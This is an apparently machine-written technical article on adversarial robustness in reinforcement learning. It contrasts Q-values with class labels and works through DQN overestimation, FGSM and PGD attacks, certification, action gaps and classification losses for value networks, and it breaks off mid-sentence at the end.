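# Q-values and class labels: adversarial robustness methods in reinforcement learning

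## Background on reinforcement learning and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when somebody deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which assign each input a class label from a fixed set, such as "cat" for a photograph. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent, which takes one action after another and learns from the rewards that follow. Many agents choose their actions by comparing Q-values, which predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. From about 2017, researchers applied the attacks and defences they had built for classifiers to such agents.

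### Markov decision processes and Q-values

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$.

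The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A Q-value, or state-action value, is an expected return. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ as

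$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a, \pi\right].$$

The agent takes $a$ once, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest that any policy can achieve, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

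The optimal Q-value of an action, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. An agent with access to $Q^*$ needs no further planning because it can take the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, in every state.

A two-state example can be solved by hand. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in A, while "go" gives no reward and moves it to B. In state B, "stay" gives a reward of 2 and leaves the agent in B, while "go" gives no reward and returns it to A. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

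If staying is the best action in B, then $Q^*(B,\text{stay}) = 2 + 0.9\,Q^*(B,\text{stay})$, so $Q^*(B,\text{stay}) = 20$. Going from A to B is therefore worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$. If going is the best action in A, then staying in A for one more step is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, and going from B to A is worth $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$. Both assumptions are correct, since 20 is greater than 16.2 in B and 18 is greater than 17.2 in A.

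| State | Action | Reward | Next state | $Q^*$ | $Q^\pi$ if the policy is "always stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 17.2 | 10 |
| A | go | 0 | B | 18 | 18 |
| B | stay | 2 | B | 20 | 20 |
| B | go | 0 | A | 16.2 | 9 |

The last column is there because a Q-value depends on the policy as well as on the state and action. Staying in A is worth 17.2 to an agent that will leave on the next step, but only 10 to an agent that will stay forever. The two optimal values in A differ by only 0.8, on a scale of about 18, and that difference determines which action the agent takes.

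### Q-learning, deep Q-networks and overestimation

An agent usually does not know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, each observed step from $s$ to $s'$ nudges one estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right],$$

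where $\alpha$ is a step size. Take the example again, with all estimates at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$. The first time the agent stays in B, the target is $2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 2$ and the estimate moves from 0 to 1. The second time, the target is $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$ and the estimate moves to 1.95. It creeps up towards 20 over many visits. The target itself contains an estimate, a practice called bootstrapping, so errors in one state's values leak into the values of the states that lead to it.

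A table of Q-values is out of the question when the state is a screen full of pixels. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues (2015) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and outputs one number per action. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives its temporal-difference loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

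with the average running over past steps that the agent has stored in a memory, the replay buffer. The parameters $\theta$ belong to the network in training. The parameters $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, an older copy that stays frozen for thousands of updates before the algorithm refreshes it. Without the frozen copy, every update would also shift the target that the network is trying to hit.

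The maximum in that target can bias it upward. Suppose a state has two actions, both truly worth 20, with current estimates of 19 and 21. The estimates are correct on average, but the target for the preceding state uses their maximum, 21. More data from the same procedure will not necessarily remove this bias, because the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a general version. If $m$ actions all have the true value $V$, and the estimates average $V$ but have a mean squared error $C > 0$, then the largest estimate exceeds $V$ by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. In the example, $C = 1$ and $m = 2$, so the bound equals the observed excess of 1. The bound holds whether the errors come from a noisy environment, an inflexible network or too little data. When the errors are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the average excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which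 is a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten.

Overestimation occurs when a learned Q-value exceeds the return that the agent obtains. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change, and neither would the policy. In practice the excess differs from state to state, and bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on Atari video games, averaged its value estimates at regular intervals, and compared them with the discounted return that the finished agent collected. In the six games that they plotted, the estimates ended up well above the actual returns. In the two most extreme cases, the agent's score fell at about the time the overestimates began to rise sharply.

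Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One picks the action and the other supplies its value:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\!\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right).$$

If $Q_1$ happens to overestimate an action's value, $Q_2$ will not necessarily overestimate it too, so the error no longer passes directly into the target. Double DQN, the deep version, avoids training a second network by using the frozen target network as $Q_2$. This brought the estimates much closer to the true returns, but the target network is a delayed copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists in Double DQN. They trained two Q-functions, each on its own samples and each supplying values for the other's targets, which reduced overestimation further and scored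 higher than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. "Slightly" usually means within an ε-ball, the set of all inputs $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The meaning of ε, called the perturbation budget, depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every pixel may change by up to ε. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

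Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that near-linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough for small input changes to have a large effect on a model's output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$, because the effects all add up in the same direction. With 1,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and a change of just 0.01 to each input, the output shifts by 1.

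The same reasoning yields an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the model's loss $L$ with respect to the input and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single FGSM step made a network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images cut the error to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error above 86%, presumably because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out.

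Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM in many small steps. After each step it projects the result back into the ε-ball, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the core of a training method. They wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

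$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. In each round, the method runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the network on the resulting adversarial examples with their original labels. A network with near-zero loss on this objective would be secure against every perturbation in the ball, including ones that nobody has tried. However, no one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better.

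Their results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, show that the strength of the attack during training matters a great deal. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The figures are accuracies for the wider of their two networks.

| Training images | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
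| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images performed very well against FGSM but had no protection against PGD, a stronger attack, because it had learned to recognise only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. The PGD-trained network did resist PGD, but it lost about eight points of accuracy on clean images.

Training on the min-max objective requires the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to $\theta$, but the worst perturbation itself changes with $\theta$. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth in $\theta$ and only one perturbation attains the maximum, this gradient equals the ordinary gradient with that perturbation held fixed. The training loop can therefore find the attack, hold it fixed and take a normal gradient step. Mądry and colleagues inferred that any worst-case perturbation gives a step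 that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that this does not always hold when several perturbations tie. For example, the maximum of $\delta\theta$ over $\delta$ between −1 and 1 is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ attains it. With $\delta$ fixed at 1, the gradient step moves $\theta$ below zero, which raises the maximum. PGD training still works in practice. On networks with common components (ReLU units and batch normalisation), it even outperformed the corrected method of Latorre and colleagues, and current theory does not explain why.

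### Two ways to certify a classifier

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's label on a given input. A failed attack does not prove this, because a different attack might succeed.

Bound propagation can prove that no perturbation in an ε-ball changes the predicted label by bounding the network's outputs over the whole ball at once. In its simplest form, it starts with an interval for each input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then a unit that computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$ must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, narrows that to between 0 and 0.9. At the last layer, if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the label cannot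 change. The intervals can be too wide because they ignore how units depend on each other. If two units both copy the same input between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This slack grows with depth, so a failed certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Tighter versions track linear functions of the input but require more computation.

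Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier from it. To label an image, the smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added and returns the most frequent label. Shifting the centre of a Gaussian a short distance can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount, so a small perturbation cannot overturn a large majority. If the top label has probability at least $p > \tfrac12$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it remains the top label for every perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, this radius is about 0.58. The method scales to very large networks, but each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network, holds only with a chosen statistical confidence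 because $p$ is estimated from samples, and applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Researchers have since adapted both techniques to reinforcement learning agents, where a proof can cover either a single action or the whole return.

### How robust image classifiers are today

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this field, mostly tracks robustness against attacks rather than certified robustness. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two self-tuning versions of PGD, a boundary attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

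*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the leaderboard's categories, the newest from 2024. The best accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28% on CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, at the smaller budget of 4/255. On clean images, the same two models score 93.6% and 78.80%, compared with 99.5% and 91.0% for the best ordinary classifiers. Some of that gap comes from older network designs, but the robust ImageNet models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary models of matching architecture.

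Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017, even though the test is now harder. It is less clear how much further it can rise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolates from models of different sizes and predicts a ceiling near 90%. People also score around 90% on the attacked images, since roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. Reaching that level by scale alone would take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top chips of 2024.

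### Attacks on what an agent observes

The attacks that matter here change only what a trained agent observes at test time, not its rewards, its training data or the dynamics of its environment. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the agent some $\hat{s}$ within the budget. The agent takes the greedy action for $\hat{s}$, and the environment responds to that action from $s$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversary of this kind, which fools the agent into a policy that is poor for its actual state. The formal model is the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary changes the observations but not the state.

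In the two-state example, an agent in A with perfect Q-values goes to B and collects a return of 18, which is the clean return. If the adversary's budget allows it to make A look like B, the agent stays in A, because staying is the best action in B. It then earns 1 per step for as long as the deception lasts, and its return under attack falls to 10, even though all four Q-values are still correct.

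Most experiments use one of two families of test environments. The first is a set of games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers run through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained their agents on 200 million frames per game. The agents saw the last four frames of the screen and chose among a handful of joystick actions. Because the input is an image, an ε-ball around an Atari screen means the same as an ε-ball around a photograph, and attacks on classifiers carry over with few changes.

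The second family uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent controls jointed bodies such as Hopper, a single hopping leg, or Half Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner. The observation is a short list of positions and velocities, and the actions are continuous forces on the joints. An agent can't compare the Q-values of infinitely many actions one by one, so these agents typically use an actor network, which proposes an action, and a critic network, which estimates its value. Pattanaik and colleagues tested Hopper, Half Cheetah and two simpler control tasks to see whether agents with few inputs are also vulnerable, since the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues relies on small changes to many inputs adding up. Even a naive attack, which samples random noise several times and keeps the sample that leads to the lowest-valued action, degraded the agents' performance.

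## What a Q-value says that a class label does not

An agent's Q-values are predictions of the return from each action, so they also show how bad each wrong action is. An attacker can use them to aim for the lowest-valued action, as Pattanaik and colleagues did, while an attacker of an image classifier only has to change the label. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between classifiers, where an attack tries to change one prediction, and agents, whose success depends on the reward they accumulate over a whole trajectory.

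### Fixed answers and moving targets

A photograph labelled "cat" keeps that label throughout training, because the label does not depend on the network's weights or on what anyone later does with the prediction. This is why Mądry and colleagues could perturb a training image and keep its original label.

The correct Q-value depends on what the agent will do later, as the value of staying in A did in the two-state example. The policy changes throughout training, so its correct Q-values change too. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) point out in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* that early exploratory policies and the final policy can produce returns of very different sizes.

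An image dataset includes correct labels, but no dataset of correct Q-values exists for an Atari game. Because of bootstrapping, the training target is partly the network's own estimate. A low temporal-difference loss therefore shows that the network's values roughly agree with each other and with the observed rewards, but checking whether they agree with the return requires running the agent.

### Testing the actions an agent would not take

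A classifier gives each class a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The loss on an image therefore doesn't depend on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

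Those other probabilities can still carry information. If a classifier is well calibrated, about one in ten of the images it gives a 10% probability of "fox" will be foxes. But a classifier can be perfectly accurate without being well calibrated, and no experiment on a single photograph of a cat can show whether the correct probability of "fox" was 2% or 4%.

Every Q-value is a prediction that an experiment can prove wrong. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a test that forces the agent to take its $i$-th best action in some state $s$, then lets it take the greedy action in every later state. If the Q-values are accurate, the average discounted return from $s$ equals $Q(s,a_i)$. Suppose the values in a state are 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0. Forcing the third action should yield about 2.0 on average. If it yields 9, the prediction is wrong, even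 though the agent would never have taken that action on its own.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared estimated values with actual returns only for greedy actions, so an agent could pass their test even if its values for all other actions were badly wrong. Korkmaz applied the stricter test to robustly trained agents, and a later section discusses the errors it revealed.

### What one mistake costs

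Call two states C and D, with three actions in each, and assume that the Q-values are correct and optimal.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Cost of taking action 2 | Cost of taking action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| D | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

If an adversary flips the greedy action to action 2, scoring the agent like a classifier counts one mistake in either state. But the flip lowers the expected return by 0.1 in C and by 9 in D, so ninety flips in states like C do as much damage as one flip in a state like D (leaving discounting aside). The choice of wrong action also matters in C, where action 3 loses eighty times as much return as action 2.

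These quantities are differences between Q-values, so they would not change if every Q-value were too high by the same amount, although the Q-values would then be wrong as predictions. The next table shows how a shift and a change of scale affect the values in C.

| Values in state C | Greedy action | Softmax probabilities | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 9.9, 2.0 | 1 | 52.5%, 47.5%, 0.02% | Correct |
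| 110.0, 109.9, 102.0 (100 added) | 1 | 52.5%, 47.5%, 0.02% | All 100 too high |
| 100, 99, 20 (multiplied by 10) | 1 | 73.1%, 26.9%, under 0.01% | All ten times too high |

Adding 100 to every logit of a classifier changes neither its label nor its probabilities, because every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{100}$, which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. Adding 100 to every Q-value of an agent also leaves the greedy action unchanged, but it makes every prediction of return false.

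Multiplying Q-values by 10 keeps their order but changes the probabilities that a softmax assigns to the actions. This is a problem for anyone who treats those probabilities as the agent's confidence, as some attacks do. If a game's designers counted rewards in cents instead of dollars, the correct Q-values would grow a hundredfold and the best policy would stay the same, but the softmax would put far more probability on the highest-valued action.

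The temporal-difference loss penalises a constant shift in the Q-values, but at most steps the error is smaller than the shift. If all values are correct and then rise by $c$, the network's prediction rises by $c$ and its target by $\gamma c$, which leaves an error of $(1-\gamma)c$. With $c = 100$, the error is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The error is the full 100 only at the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the values can therefore be far from correct while most training errors are small.

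### From single mistakes to lost return

An episode contains many actions, and one mistake can lead to states where the next mistake is worse. The performance difference identity gives the exact total. Write $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$ for the optimal value of a state and $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from that state. Then

$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

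The left side is the return that $\pi$ loses compared with the best policy. Each bracket on the right is the return lost by taking one action and then acting optimally. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The expectation is over the states that $\pi$ visits, which may be quite different from those an optimal agent would visit.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof for any two policies. For the optimal policy it goes like this. By the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. Each term of the sum therefore equals, on average,

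$$\gamma^t V^*(s_t) - \gamma^t r_t - \gamma^{t+1}V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The last part of each term cancels the first part of the next. This leaves $V^*(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards, and the expected sum of those rewards is $V^\pi(s_0)$.

In the two-state example, when the adversary makes A look like B, each "stay" loses $18 - 17.2 = 0.8$ in value. The discounted losses sum to $0.8 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 8$, which matches the drop in return from 18 to 10.

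Repeating a mistake can multiply the loss by less than ten, even with the same discount factor. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with an endless supply of cake. Eating brings an immediate reward but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining brings no reward but is better by a small amount $\varepsilon$ (here an amount of return, not a perturbation budget). An agent that always eats loses $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, or about $1.8\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, because it can repeat the mistake only while it stays in the good state.

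The identity also settles when a count of flipped actions is informative. Suppose that an agent acts optimally except where an adversary flips its action. Let $f$ be the share of steps with a flip, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and let $c$ be the average cost of a flip under the same weights. Then

$$\text{lost return} = \frac{f\,c}{1-\gamma}.$$

So the share of flipped actions predicts lost return when the average loss per flip is about the same across the cases being compared. This is plausible for one agent in one game under random flips at slightly different rates, but it is a poor assumption when the adversary chooses when to attack. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an attack that flips half of all actions, with a loss of 0.1 per flip as in state C, lowers the return by 0.5. An attack that flips only 2% of actions, with a loss of 9 per flip as in state D, lowers it by 1.8.

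Schott and colleagues illustrate the same point with a narrow bridge. In open terrain, where nearby states have similar futures, the agent will recover even if an adversary hides almost everything from it. But if the adversary hides the agent's position on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible. Because the bridge takes only a few steps, action flips there would barely change a flip rate averaged over the whole journey.

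Real agents are not optimal, so an attack may occasionally push one into a better action. The general form of the identity allows for this by replacing $V^*$ and $Q^*$ with the values of the agent's own clean policy. The sum then equals the clean return minus the return under attack, and individual terms can be negative. Both forms need true Q-values, so a result computed from the network's estimates is only as good as those estimates.

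### The action gap

The action gap of a state is the difference between its highest and second-highest Q-values:

$$G(Q,s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(s,a),$$

where $a^*$ is the greedy action. The gap is 0.1 in state C, 9 in D and 0.8 in A. It is the smallest price that an agent can pay for a single wrong action, provided the values are correct.

Gaps are often tiny compared with the Q-values themselves, because the agent can choose again a moment later. Suppose the agent in the two-state example makes ten decisions in the time it used to make one. Each step now brings a tenth of the reward, and the discount factor becomes $0.9^{0.1} \approx 0.9895$, so that the same stretch of time has the same discount. The optimal value of A is still about 19, but the gap there, which is the loss from staying one step too long, shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.1. Staying forever still lowers the return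 by about 9, because the agent now makes the mistake ten times as often.

Bellemare and colleagues studied a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually takes at least 50,000 steps, so no single push on the handlebars has much effect on whether it gets there. Atari games are similar because the agent chooses a new action every four frames, or fifteen times a second.

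A small gap makes the greedy action fragile. In state C, the top two values swap if each is off by just over 0.05 in opposite directions, while in state D each must be off by more than 4.5. If a perturbation shifts the network's values by about the same amount in both states, an adversary will flip actions most easily in states where a single flip reduces the return least. A high flip rate may then do much less harm than it appears to, unless the adversary can keep causing flips.

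The same fragility troubles ordinary learning, where the errors come from the network instead of an adversary. Bellemare and colleagues responded by changing the learning target so as to lower the values of non-greedy actions. One version, advantage learning, subtracts a fraction of the difference between a state's best value and the value of the action in question:

$$\text{new target} = \text{old target} - \alpha\left[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right], \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

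They proved that when exact values are stored in a table, the best value in each state still converges to $V^*$ and suboptimal actions remain suboptimal. On 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 and lower on one, with a median improvement of 8.4%. In the one game where they inspected the values, its estimates were also lower and more realistic than DQN's.

This is a real objection to the idea that every Q-value should be accurate. The modified agents have deliberately wrong values for losing actions, at least by the usual definition, and they play better. An agent that always takes its greedy action has no direct use for the other actions' values. But the proof does not guarantee that the order of the losing actions is preserved. If the values of actions 2 and 3 in state C are swapped, the greedy policy stays the same, but an agent that cannot take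 action 1 will lose 8 instead of 0.1. Korkmaz argues on similar grounds that the gap should not be widened so far that it changes this order. In practice, the order matters only if something relies on the values below the top one, such as an adversary, a safety filter, or a human who wants to know the next-best option.

### One-step problems

When $\gamma = 0$, future rewards do not count. The Q-value of an action is then its expected immediate reward, $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a]$, and the target no longer depends on a policy or on the network's own estimates. The agent is a classifier whose mistakes lose different amounts of reward, a setting known as cost-sensitive classification. If the reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, all mistakes lose the same amount and the problem is ordinary classification. The Q-value of a class is then the probability that it is correct,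 and lost reward equals the excess error rate.

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this one-step setting with training data that list the reward of every action. Let $f$ be the learned values, $\hat a$ the greedy action under $f$, and $a^*$ the truly best action. They show that

$$\text{lost reward} \le \mathbb{E}\,|r(s,a^*) - f(s,a^*)| + \mathbb{E}\,|r(s,\hat a) - f(s,\hat a)|,$$

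where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward. The proof needs only the fact that $f(s,\hat a)$ is at least as large as $f(s,a^*)$. Accurate values therefore guarantee good decisions. The converse fails, since adding 100 to every value makes the right side enormous and leaves the decisions alone.

So one-step problems have no moving target, but some mistakes are still worse than others, and each value can still be tested against an observed reward.

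### Networks that output action probabilities

Many agents have a policy network that outputs a probability for each action, usually through a softmax, just as a classifier does for each class. Adding 100 to all the softmax's input scores is harmless, because the probabilities stay the same and the scores, unlike Q-values, are not estimates of return.

There is still no fixed answer to compare the output with, and a flipped action still lowers the expected return by whatever amount the Q-values imply. The identity above applies to any policy, including one that never computes a Q-value. Training such a network also commonly involves a critic, which separately estimates the return, and errors in the critic's predictions have consequences.

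*Start Classifying* (2026) examines these consequences in language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the value of a state is therefore the probability that the final answer will be right. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt according to the advantage, which here is the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

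If the true probability of success is 0.2, an accurate critic gives successful attempts an advantage of 0.8 and failures −0.2, which average zero over many attempts. A critic that predicts 0.5 gives them 0.5 and −0.5, which average −0.3, so the model learns too little from its rare successes and too much from its failures. Adding a constant to the critic's predictions therefore distorts what the model learns, even though adding a constant to all of the policy network's scores doesn't change the policy.

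A policy network outputs action probabilities and doesn't predict returns, so a penalty that only keeps those probabilities steady under perturbation can't corrupt return predictions in that network. But an agent that acts directly on its Q-values uses the same numbers to choose an action and to predict its return.

### Value networks trained as classifiers

The hardest case for a neat distinction is a network that learns Q-values with a classification loss. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced the squared error in DQN and several other methods with cross-entropy. Their network divides a range of possible values into bins with centres $z_1, \dots, z_m$. For each action it outputs a probability $p_i(s,a)$ for every bin, and the Q-value is the mean:

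$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(s,a)\,z_i.$$

The softmax runs over the value bins of one action, not over the actions. The agent still picks the action whose distribution has the highest mean, which is its Q-value. If the network gives an action probability one half of a value of 0 and one half of a value of 20, the Q-value is 10, although the bin at 10 has zero probability. A perturbation can therefore change the most probable bin without changing the greedy action, or the other way round.

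The training target is the same as in DQN, converted into probabilities. Suppose the bins are at 0, 10 and 20 and the target is 18. A one-hot encoding puts all the probability on the nearest bin, 20, which introduces an error of 2 that bootstrapping passes on to other states. A two-hot encoding puts 0.2 on 10 and 0.8 on 20, which gives the correct mean of 18. The method that worked best, HL-Gauss, centres a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area under the curve that falls inside it, usually spreading the probability over about six bins.

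Across 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error, while two-hot did worse. The gains were often bigger with larger networks, including a 67% higher peak score in simulated robotic grasping. A softmax over bins brought no benefit when the loss was still squared error, so much of the gain must come from the cross-entropy loss.

Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on a fixed dataset with both Q-learning and SARSA. In Q-learning, the target policy changes along with the network. SARSA uses the next action recorded in the data, so its policy is fixed. Most of the advantage of HL-Gauss, the classification loss, disappeared under SARSA. The loss therefore seems to help partly by coping better with changing targets, a problem that does not arise with class labels.

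Value bins also have an order and a distance, unlike class labels such as "cat" and "truck", so mistaking 10 for 11 is a smaller error than mistaking it for 90. *Start Classifying* compared several encodings with regression on a model with seven billion parameters, measuring average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems. Regression with squared error reached 15.9%, one-hot bins 14.9%, a simple success-or-failure classifier 15.5%, two-hot bins 17.6% and HL-Gauss 18.7%. By this measure, classification improved on regression only when the encoding preserved how far apart the values are.

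Classification losses have since become common for critics. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists SimbaV2 and BRC as recent methods that use them, and *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found such a loss crucial to its algorithm. Ayoub and colleagues offer a partial theoretical reason. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the two-class version of cross-entropy has its minimum at the true mean, as squared error does, but it can reach a small average error with far less data than squared error if the best policy almost always succeeds. Their experiments cover only one task, balancing a pendulum.

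Using bins also creates a problem, because someone has to choose their range. If the highest bin is at 20, the network cannot represent a return of 25. This limits overestimation but also rules out some correct values. A very wide range would include those values but make the bins coarser. Chang and colleagues found that no single range suited every policy an agent has during training, so they had the network learn the endpoints as it trained. This matched fixed-range HL-Gauss on most control tasks and beat it on several.

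Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, take the idea further by treating the return as the class and estimating how probable the action would be under each possible return. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a distribution over returns, whose mean is the Q-value. But the network's estimates are only approximate and their scale is unknown, so the classification losses alone do not ensure that this mean matches the target. They therefore add back a squared-error term between the Q-value and its target.

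## Three meanings of robustness for an agent

A robust classifier assigns the same label when someone perturbs the input. For an agent, "robust" can mean that its greedy action stays the same, that its Q-values barely change, or that it still collects a high return. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Let $B(s)$ be the set of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. It is usually an ε-ball around $s$. Greedy-action invariance holds in $s$ if

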